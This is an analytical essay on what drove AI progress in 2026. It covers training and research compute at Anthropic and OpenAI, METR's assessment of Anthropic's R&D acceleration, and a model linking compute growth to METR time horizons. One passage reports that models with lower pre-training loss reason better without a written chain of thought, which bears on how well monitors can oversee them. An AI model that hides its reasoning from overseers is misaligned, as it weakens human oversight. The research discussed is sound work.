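When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its large lead over earlier Claude models looked like evidence that bigger training runs were again producing large improvements. Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that the company had used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train it, 50 times as much as for GPT-4. He expected that larger or better pre-training explained much of the improvement. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that 10²⁷ FLOP would be roughly in line with the long-run trend. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1.4 to 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026. The model's price also suggested it was large, since Anthropic charged five times as much per token as for Claude Opus 4.6.

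In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had generally used much less compute than people assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less, including some that had pushed the frontier forward. These models came more than three years after GPT-4, yet each used less than five times its total compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Willison (2025), and Anthropic said at the time that future models would be much bigger.

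McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos Preview may be an exception. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, backslashN notes that the total includes RL. Vladimir Nesov replies that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He supposes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5, about a third of Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview. Both numbers are guesses by outsiders, and Anthropic has not published a figure.

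For the smaller models, the disclosure is strong evidence that ever larger training runs were not the main source of progress in 2026. Better methods probably account for much of it. Nesov estimates that new pre-training techniques gave Anthropic the equivalent of about three times as much compute during the year. Distillation may also have contributed, and he suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger model. Counting only the FLOP of a single training run might leave out the compute used for the larger model and for the experiments behind the new techniques.

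### The models of 2026

No public analysis has yet divided the gains of a 2026 model among the uses of compute, as Ord did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This would be harder now because pre-training has been improving alongside RL and inference, so the gap between an old and a new model at equal output length would include better pre-training as well as more RL.

Pre-training and inference can also partly substitute for each other. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with a lower pre-training loss or certain design changes are better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. A better pre-trained model may therefore solve in its first few tokens a problem that an older model could solve only by writing out many steps. An analysis like Ord's would show a smaller contribution from inference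 in this case, even if the model could still benefit from long reasoning on harder problems.

Pachocki goes further and argues that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. A strong version of this claim is hard to reconcile with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, since 22 points is a large gain for models whose pre-training loss was almost the same. The ECI trend also had not obviously steepened by September 2026, although OpenAI's loss had been falling much faster since February. Some of the models with the lowest losses may have come too late to be included in those data. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 combined a large fall in loss with a clear rise in capability, but the rise could reflect better pre-training, more RL or both.

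A developer could measure the contribution of each use of compute directly by testing an older and a newer pre-trained model, each with and without the same RL, under short and long limits on reasoning. The eight scores would show what each change adds alone and how much its effect depends on the others. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading companies' models because those companies seldom release a model as it was before post-training.

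## Research compute and the speed of algorithmic progress

Better methods probably account for much of the progress of 2026, so the pace depends on what makes methods improve. Researchers, AI assistance and research compute all contribute, and each contributes more when the others grow, so their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic is the best-documented case. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance. Karthik Tadepalli replied that nearly half of that 80% probably came from extra compute for experiments.

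### How compute buys better methods

To test an idea, such as a new way of filtering training data, a researcher writes the code and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison on larger models, since some improvements shrink or disappear as models get larger. The few changes that still help go into the next full training run.

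Suppose a full training run takes 10,000 units of compute. A team tests 1,000 ideas at 1 unit each, then the best 100 at 10 units each and the best 10 at 500 units each. This research takes 7,000 units, 5,000 of them for the ten largest tests. If AI agents write the code for ten times as many ideas, the first round alone takes 10,000 units. The team then has to find more compute, run smaller tests or leave most of the new ideas untried. Smaller tests are risky. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods looked better in short runs but fell behind in long ones.

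Some improvements also help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines a decade in which, by an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by more than four orders of magnitude, while developers' use of compute rose by seven orders of magnitude. It finds that only a minor share of that efficiency gain came from improvements that save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and that the rest depended on scale.

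For example, a new design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two at 10²⁰ FLOP, with that factor doubling for every hundredfold increase in compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same design would reduce compute by a factor of 16, and the additional factor of eight would come entirely from training bigger models. A developer that never trains above 10²⁰ FLOP would get only the factor of two. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the model size and the older method that researchers choose for the comparison, and companies with the most compute have gained the most from new methods.

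Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. The usual formula, effective compute, treats a tenfold better algorithm as always worth ten times the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers could greatly improve methods, but their company would have to wait for its training compute to catch up before it got the full benefit.

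The truth probably lies between the two formulas, and the size of the residual is uncertain. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. The 3.5-fold annual improvement that Whitfill and colleagues use is therefore rough, and some of that improvement might disappear if training runs stopped growing.

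### How far researchers can replace compute

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Ryan Greenblatt's version for AI research, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is

research output = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. Doubling labour alone raises output 1.46-fold, doubling compute alone raises it 1.37-fold, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labour yields about 0.55% more output.

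Greenblatt defines faster labour strictly. A fourfold speed-up means that AI assistance is worth as much to the company as having each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. This is a much larger gain than writing code four times as fast.

The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input can always make up for less of the other, though less and less efficiently. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. In a Cobb-Douglas function σ is 1. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so the scarcer one limits how much the other can add. The table shows research output, starting from 1, if labour grows and compute stays fixed,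 with Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 as the weights.

| σ | Labour grows 10-fold | Labour grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 320 |

Forecasts of what fully automated research could do depend heavily on σ. At a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour would raise output only about 2.2-fold, whereas at a σ of 2, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output enormously with no additional chips.

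In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of how easily leading AI companies can replace researchers with compute, based on how the companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily make this substitution will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions won't change the mix.

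The baseline model treats labour and compute as strong substitutes. The alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, treats them as strong complements, with σ close to 0. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its largest models are also ten times as big, it can run ten times as many small experiments but no more full-sized ones. How well labour can substitute for compute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the example of scale-dependent improvements suggests that they sometimes can't.

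The data aren't sufficient to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had trouble measuring research compute and wages. AI companies pay staff largely in shares, which have risen sharply in value, and some have obtained compute through partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, so market prices may not reflect what they paid. The two results are best read as showing that σ is still unknown.

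### An estimate from lines of code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI has sped up research labour at Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI didn't help with the other half, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

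The figure varies only from 2.75 to 2.91, whether coding and other work are fairly strong complements, fairly strong substitutes or anything in between. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers will have moved their time out of coding, so coding must have become more than 20 times as fast to yield eight times the code. Other work then speeds up because researchers spend the freed time on it. If code can replace other work, researchers will have moved their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to yield the same amount of code.

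The weak point is the count of lines of code. In an early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Dividing the eightfold increase by a central value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. A version of the model in which AI helps less with important code then gives a labour speed-up of about 2. People also write code they hardly need when it takes no effort. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with it, and any help from AI with work other than coding would raise it.

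In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold labour speed-up makes research only 1.8 times as fast if compute doesn't change, and doubling the speed of research would take a 3.5-fold speed-up. Researchers can therefore feel much more productive while their company's models improve only somewhat faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses findings from inside Anthropic to assess whether the company's models are improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up is due to AI. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

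According to the assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw measures of pre-training and RL, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

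Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for the speedup is Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
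| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval in the first row reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider because the result also depends on how hard the benchmarks are assumed to be relative to one another, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the ECI's long-standing problem that ten points may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

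METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so some of its speed-up may be catching up. The much less dramatic figure of 1.4 is more relevant for the industry as a whole.

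Data on unreleased models made a lasting speed-up more plausible. The results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. METR dated each internal model to when most Anthropic employees could use it, and the newer ones stayed on the faster trend. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

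Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said these details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

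Anthropic's numbers were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

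### How much METR attributes to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for most of the faster pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the figure of about 80% tentative. It is a subjective estimate, and the reasons for it are redacted.

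The interviews show how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Such impressions can be far from the truth. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although they had little experience with the tools, which were also much weaker.

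Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the labour speed-up would have to be for AI to have doubled the pace by itself. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they must improve by more than twice the old rate. For instance, if training compute triples each year and methods improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 10.5-fold. Doubling that pace means growth of about 110-fold, and if compute still only triples, methods must improve nearly 37-fold, which is 2.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
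2. Labour is only one input to finding better methods. If labour and research compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old path, the labour speed-up must be the square of this, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

She notes that this roughly matches the employees' twelvefold figure. It is also about four times Kwa's estimate, although his was for the spring, when the models were weaker. One way to close the gap is to drop the second step's assumption that research compute stayed on its earlier trend.

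METR's finding concerns the further speed-up since October 2025. The speed-up that began in 2024 falls inside METR's baseline period. METR thinks other factors were still important in late 2025, so its assessment gives no reason to think AI assistance caused the faster progress of 2024 and early 2025. RL and longer reasoning remain the better explanation for that period.

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

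Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. He uses Greenblatt's formula. One more unit of research compute adds

0.45 × (L ÷ C)^0.55

to research output. Suppose that AI makes researchers K times as productive, and take K to be 4. If compute stays the same, each extra unit of it now adds 4^0.55, or 2.14 times, as much as before. As long as compute costs the same per unit and research output is worth as much as before, the company should keep adding compute until this return falls back to its old level. That happens when L ÷ C is back where it started, which means that compute has also grown fourfold.

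Research output then rises by

4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 2.14 × 1.87 = 4.

On a logarithmic scale, faster labour accounts for 55% of the rise and extra compute for 45%, regardless of the value of K. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that figure includes the effect of the extra compute, AI's own share is 55% of 80%, or 44%, and research compute's share is 36%. The remaining 20% comes from other causes, such as hiring.

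Only compute growth above the old trend counts towards a speed-up, because the old pace already reflects growth at the old rate. The same reasoning lowers Cotra's estimate. If research compute grew in step with labour, a two- to threefold labour speed-up, rather than a four- to ninefold one, would be enough at her second step, and that range includes Kwa's figure.

Tadepalli's result depends on the exponents and on how much compute the company actually added. The table shows several cases for a K of 4. The joint gain, which labour and compute produce together, is 80% of the acceleration.

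| Assumption | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's basic case | 4-fold | 55% | 44% |
| The cost of an extra unit doubles with each doubling of compute | 1.6-fold | 78% | 62% |
| The company has made a third of the adjustment | 1.6-fold | 79% | 63% |
| Exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute | 4-fold | 80% | 64% |
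| Exponents of 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute | 4-fold | 40% | 32% |
| No extra research compute | none | 100% | 80% |

Rising costs, in the second row, are the most serious challenge. Research compute comes either from new chips or from chips that would otherwise train models or serve customers, and each further unit taken from those uses displaces something more valuable than the last. For AI's share of the joint gain to reach 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.4-fold with each doubling. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, puts Tadepalli's figure at about 2.5. It adds that if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

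A company might also move its compute too slowly. AI's share would reach 80% only if, after a year, Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since leading companies constantly think about how to allocate compute. But a company can know the best allocation and still be unable to reach it, because customer demand and existing training plans tie up its chips.

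With full adjustment and constant costs, AI's share of the joint gain equals labour's exponent. A company that minimises costs under a Cobb-Douglas formula spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI estimates in which staff cost less than research compute. That would put labour's exponent below one half and AI's share below his 44%. This estimate is approximate, because share-based pay makes the cost of staff hard to measure and AI agents are now part of the labour.

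Some of the staff remarks support Tadepalli. One researcher told METR that the bottleneck was no longer code, only ideas and compute. But METR said that it expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next year. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can expand its experimental compute as needed. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that researchers have found ways to learn more from small experiments.

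His argument infers what Anthropic did from what would have been sensible. Checking it would require knowing how much the company's research compute grew before and after October 2025, and those figures aren't public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, but one snapshot can't show a change in growth. For now, a share of 44% to 64% for AI seems more likely than the full 80%, because it would be strange for a company to make its researchers several times as productive and give them no extra compute. That range assumes METR's 80% estimate is correct, though, and the estimate is itself uncertain.

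Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably attribute the gain from that compute to AI, though the gain also required the chips. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting the effect of a limit on research compute. He thinks his result favours such a limit. In his example, a company held to its old research compute would work 2.14 times as fast instead of four times.

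### Researchers made of chips

Labour and compute are also becoming harder to tell apart. If each researcher at a company uses $2,000 of AI a day, the company spends $500,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days. It is then buying much of its research labour as inference compute.

Agents can't yet replace researchers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

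As agents take over more of the work, research output should respond more strongly to compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research compute raises output 1.37-fold when all the researchers are human. If agents did all the labour, and doubling the compute used to run them doubled that labour, the company would maximise output by putting 55% of its research compute into running agents and 45% into experiments. Doubling the total would then double both inputs, and therefore research output. A chip shortage would also reduce both inputs, since agents and experiments would compete for the same supply.

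Cotra warns that if faster research produces better AI researchers, who speed up research again, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A fixed supply of chips doesn't rule this out, because better models can supply more labour from the same chips. But that labour would still need experiments to test its ideas, and ideas that pay off only in very large models would also need larger training runs. The supply of compute would stop the loop early if the second of Whitfill and Wu's models is right, but might hardly slow it if the first is right.

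## A model linking the growth of compute to the pace of progress

Developers may not be able to keep multiplying their compute at the present rate. In November 2025 Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They concluded that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth. Under OpenAI's spending plans at the time, this would delay some milestones by several years. But their model depends on strong assumptions, and the horizon has since grown faster than it predicts.

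### Deriving the formula

The derivation uses four quantities:

- Y, the 50% time horizon
- C, the compute that goes into training a model
- E, the compute that goes into experiments
- A, the multiplier for algorithmic progress, so that A × C is effective compute

All the growth rates are logarithmic. Compute that quadruples every year grows at ln 4, or 1.39 a year, and compute that doubles every year grows at half that rate, ln 2 or 0.69.

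The starting assumption is that the horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else:

Y = F(A × C),

where F can be any smooth function. It follows that

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A),

where ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. From the Llama and Qwen models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

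For the growth of A, they borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the rate at which methods improve. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods get better. Researchers do not appear in the equation because the model assumes that only compute for experiments limits their progress.

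Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When E^λ grows faster than A^β, this ratio rises and methods improve faster. When it grows more slowly, the ratio falls and methods improve more slowly. The two therefore end up growing at the same rate, which gives

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

At the recent pace of compute growth, any adjustment is half complete within months, so the model leaves out this delay. It also leaves out the time between getting new chips and releasing an AI model trained on them.

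Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute. C, E and their total all grow at the same rate in that case, and the equations combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute.

Small shifts in the shares cause only small errors in the formula. If compute for experiments makes up 90% of the total and quadruples every year while training compute only triples, the formula overstates the growth of the horizon by about a tenth.

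The last step uses history. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. That is possible in this model only if ε stayed constant, which makes F a power law. METR supports half of this premise, having found that an exponential curve fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. If the power law also holds in future, then

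future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

A forecaster can use this formula without knowing ε, λ or β.

### A worked example

Suppose that compute has quadrupled every year while the horizon has doubled every seven months. Their continuous growth rates are then 1.39 a year for compute and 1.19 a year for the horizon, and the ratio of the horizon's rate to compute's is 0.86. If compute then only doubles every year, its growth rate falls to 0.69. The horizon grows at 0.86 × 0.69, or 0.59 a year, and takes 14 months to double.

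| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months |
| 1.5-fold | 24 months |

If compute stopped growing altogether, methods would still improve for a while, but more and more slowly as ideas got harder to find.

Leaving researchers out of the model makes little difference, at least while the researchers are human. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the equation and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If companies that cut back on chips also cut back on hiring, the reduction is closer to 50%.

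### The forecast from OpenAI's plans

To apply the formula, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI data. They chose OpenAI because it had the most data on both compute and horizons. For later years, they used the company's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would continue to grow after 2030 as fast as in the final year of the projections. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, after which its growth slows.

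Models would reach a one-month horizon (about 167 hours of work) at 50% reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by about seven years, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by only about two years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings they require come after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 at the start of 2028, a milestone two doublings away on that date comes 14 months late, and one five doublings away comes 35 months late. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left to reach a given length when the slowdown begins.

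The delays could also be longer. The lines for Llama and Qwen flatten slightly at the top, which might mean that ε falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this. It matched the data a little better and raised the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. They treat their main results as minimum delays if returns to compute diminish, and as maximum delays if returns increase.

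### Compute and horizons since the forecast

The projected slowdown is still more than a year away, so recent data can test only the early part of the forecast. So far, compute has kept to its old trend. Epoch AI cites testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI also expects computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold this year. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year, so a forecast based on OpenAI alone leaves out Anthropic's faster growth.

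OpenAI's plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion, though the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

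Even the larger plan implies a slowdown. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to total $856 billion by the end of 2030. If a dollar buys a third more compute each year, roughly as the 2026 figures imply, compute grows 2.2-fold a year. In the worked example, that gives a doubling time of about 12 months, compared with about 15 months under the $600 billion plan. The real slowdown may be less smooth, and the totals include compute for serving customers, which the model leaves out.

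The formula has done worse at predicting the horizon itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the month the forecast came out. With compute still on its old trend, the horizon should have doubled every seven months and reached about 17.5 hours a year later. By Faisal's account, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues put recent models at about a working week, or 40 hours, which implies a doubling time of about four months. To fit the formula, compute would have had to grow about elevenfold in a year.

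The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, and the gap between 17 and 40 hours is no larger than the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered possible. But the assumption of constant growth no longer looks safe, because growth was already too fast for it on a single set of tasks. On METR's January tasks, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, and METR found that the full trend since 2019 fits a straight line slightly less well with these tasks than with the original ones.

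The choice of past period therefore affects the forecast as much as the size of the slowdown does. If fourfold growth in compute now corresponds to a four-month doubling time, slowing to twofold growth lengthens the doubling time to eight months, which is still close to the pace of 2019 to 2025.

### Trends that rose together

The ratio in the formula comes from two quantities that both rose steadily. Staff, data and investment rose over the same years, and any of them could replace compute in the calculation and produce an equally tidy ratio. The historical trends alone cannot show that compute caused the horizon to grow. That claim has to rest on the equations and other evidence.

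Whitfill and colleagues directly test only the effect of training compute, by comparing models within the Llama and Qwen families. Models in one family share the same methods, so this comparison can't test whether methods improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. The researchers cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With that value, more training compute accounts for about half of the effect in the formula and better methods for the other half. The researchers also point out that other theories with a constant ε would pass the Llama and Qwen test. Their estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year has a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, which is consistent with very different explanations.

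The horizon also includes gains from using more inference compute for longer reasoning, but the formula attributes these gains to training and experiments. If companies later have to limit how much each model reasons, progress could slow even if R&D compute stays on trend. The horizon could also grow with R&D compute below trend if models get better at using long runs.

The growth of RL may also have distorted the ratio, since the horizon could grow unusually fast per unit of added compute while RL was catching up with pre-training. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. If that is right, the fast period was a one-off gain and the older ratio is the better guide. The November measurements show no return to the older pace.

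The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could have had a similar effect by making ε temporarily high while models were crossing it. On longer tasks, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a constant ε is more plausible for the milestones in the forecast than for the period the ratio comes from.

### Software progress that sustains itself

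By design, the model excludes a software-only singularity, in which advances in AI speed up AI research, so that progress keeps accelerating with little or no extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

The first equation still holds if methods improve for other reasons, so it can show how much difference that improvement would make. The next table fixes ε at 0.454 and varies only the growth of compute and the improvement in methods.

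| Growth in compute per year | Improvement in methods per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold | 14 months |
| 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 7-fold | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 7-fold | 14-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 12-fold | 24-fold | 6 months |

The top row matches the historical pace because the 3.5-fold figure came from the same equation. In the second row, methods slow down along with compute, as the model assumes. If methods instead keep improving at their old rate, the doubling time rises only to nine months. If they improve sevenfold a year, the slowdown in compute has no effect on the horizon. In the bottom row, methods improve at twice their old logarithmic rate, and the horizon grows faster than it did before the slowdown.

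That last case is plausible. Cotra's calculation from METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that methods there are improving two to three times as fast as they used to. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout, and if Tadepalli is right, extra research compute caused part of the gain. METR's finding therefore can't show how fast methods would improve at a company whose compute was growing more slowly.

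AI assistance could also speed up progress without breaking the link to compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't model this case, but the labour equation in their appendix allows a rough calculation. Suppose that AI systems do all the research labour, and that methods twice as efficient let the same chips supply twice as much labour. The equation gives labour a weight of 0.67. A 1% improvement in methods then adds 1% to labour, which eventually improves methods by a further 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64%. That improvement adds 0.64% of itself, and so on. The total is

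1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8.

For the same growth in compute, methods would thus improve about 2.8 times as fast on the logarithmic scale, and the horizon would grow about 1.9 times as fast. The loop would amplify progress but would not make it accelerate indefinitely, and halving the growth of compute would still halve the pace of progress in the long run.

Progress runs away only if each round of improvement is at least as large as the one before. With a labour weight of 0.67, that happens when λ ÷ β exceeds about 1.5. The estimate of 0.95 is below this, but it comes from one company and a period when people did nearly all the research. The calculation also assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other, which is unsettled.

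### Milestones that arrive before a slowdown

Joel Becker, who works at METR and helped write the forecast, has since become more doubtful about how much a slowdown will matter. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he writes that capabilities are advancing so fast that remarkable milestones will probably arrive before slower compute growth has much effect. He also writes that the assumption that all algorithmic progress ultimately depends on compute may be too strong. Only a fraction of that progress might depend on compute, and AI labour might add enough research effort to outweigh a shortage of chips.

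Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, would strengthen his point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment to calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers without AI. One of their simpler methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line and reaches the threshold by the end of 2027, even if AI assistance brings no further acceleration.

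If these dates are right, the milestone comes before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues projected. But all the forecasts depend on METR's estimate for a single company, and most of the evidence for that estimate is secret. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' main model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. They treat that surprise as a reason to move their forecasts earlier, but it is also a reason to doubt that the revised model will do much better.

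Becker's doubts about METR's trend complicate his conclusion. He suspects that the tasks used to measure the horizon now resemble the tasks that companies use for RL, and that some of the longest ones suit AI because an agent can check its score as it works. Chance may also have contributed, since the trend has only about 20 effective data points. In his informal picture, pre-training improves nearly every skill, and RL adds progress in the fields a company chooses. If so, general ability could still be doubling only every six months or so, and milestones outside software would come later than the headline trend suggests.

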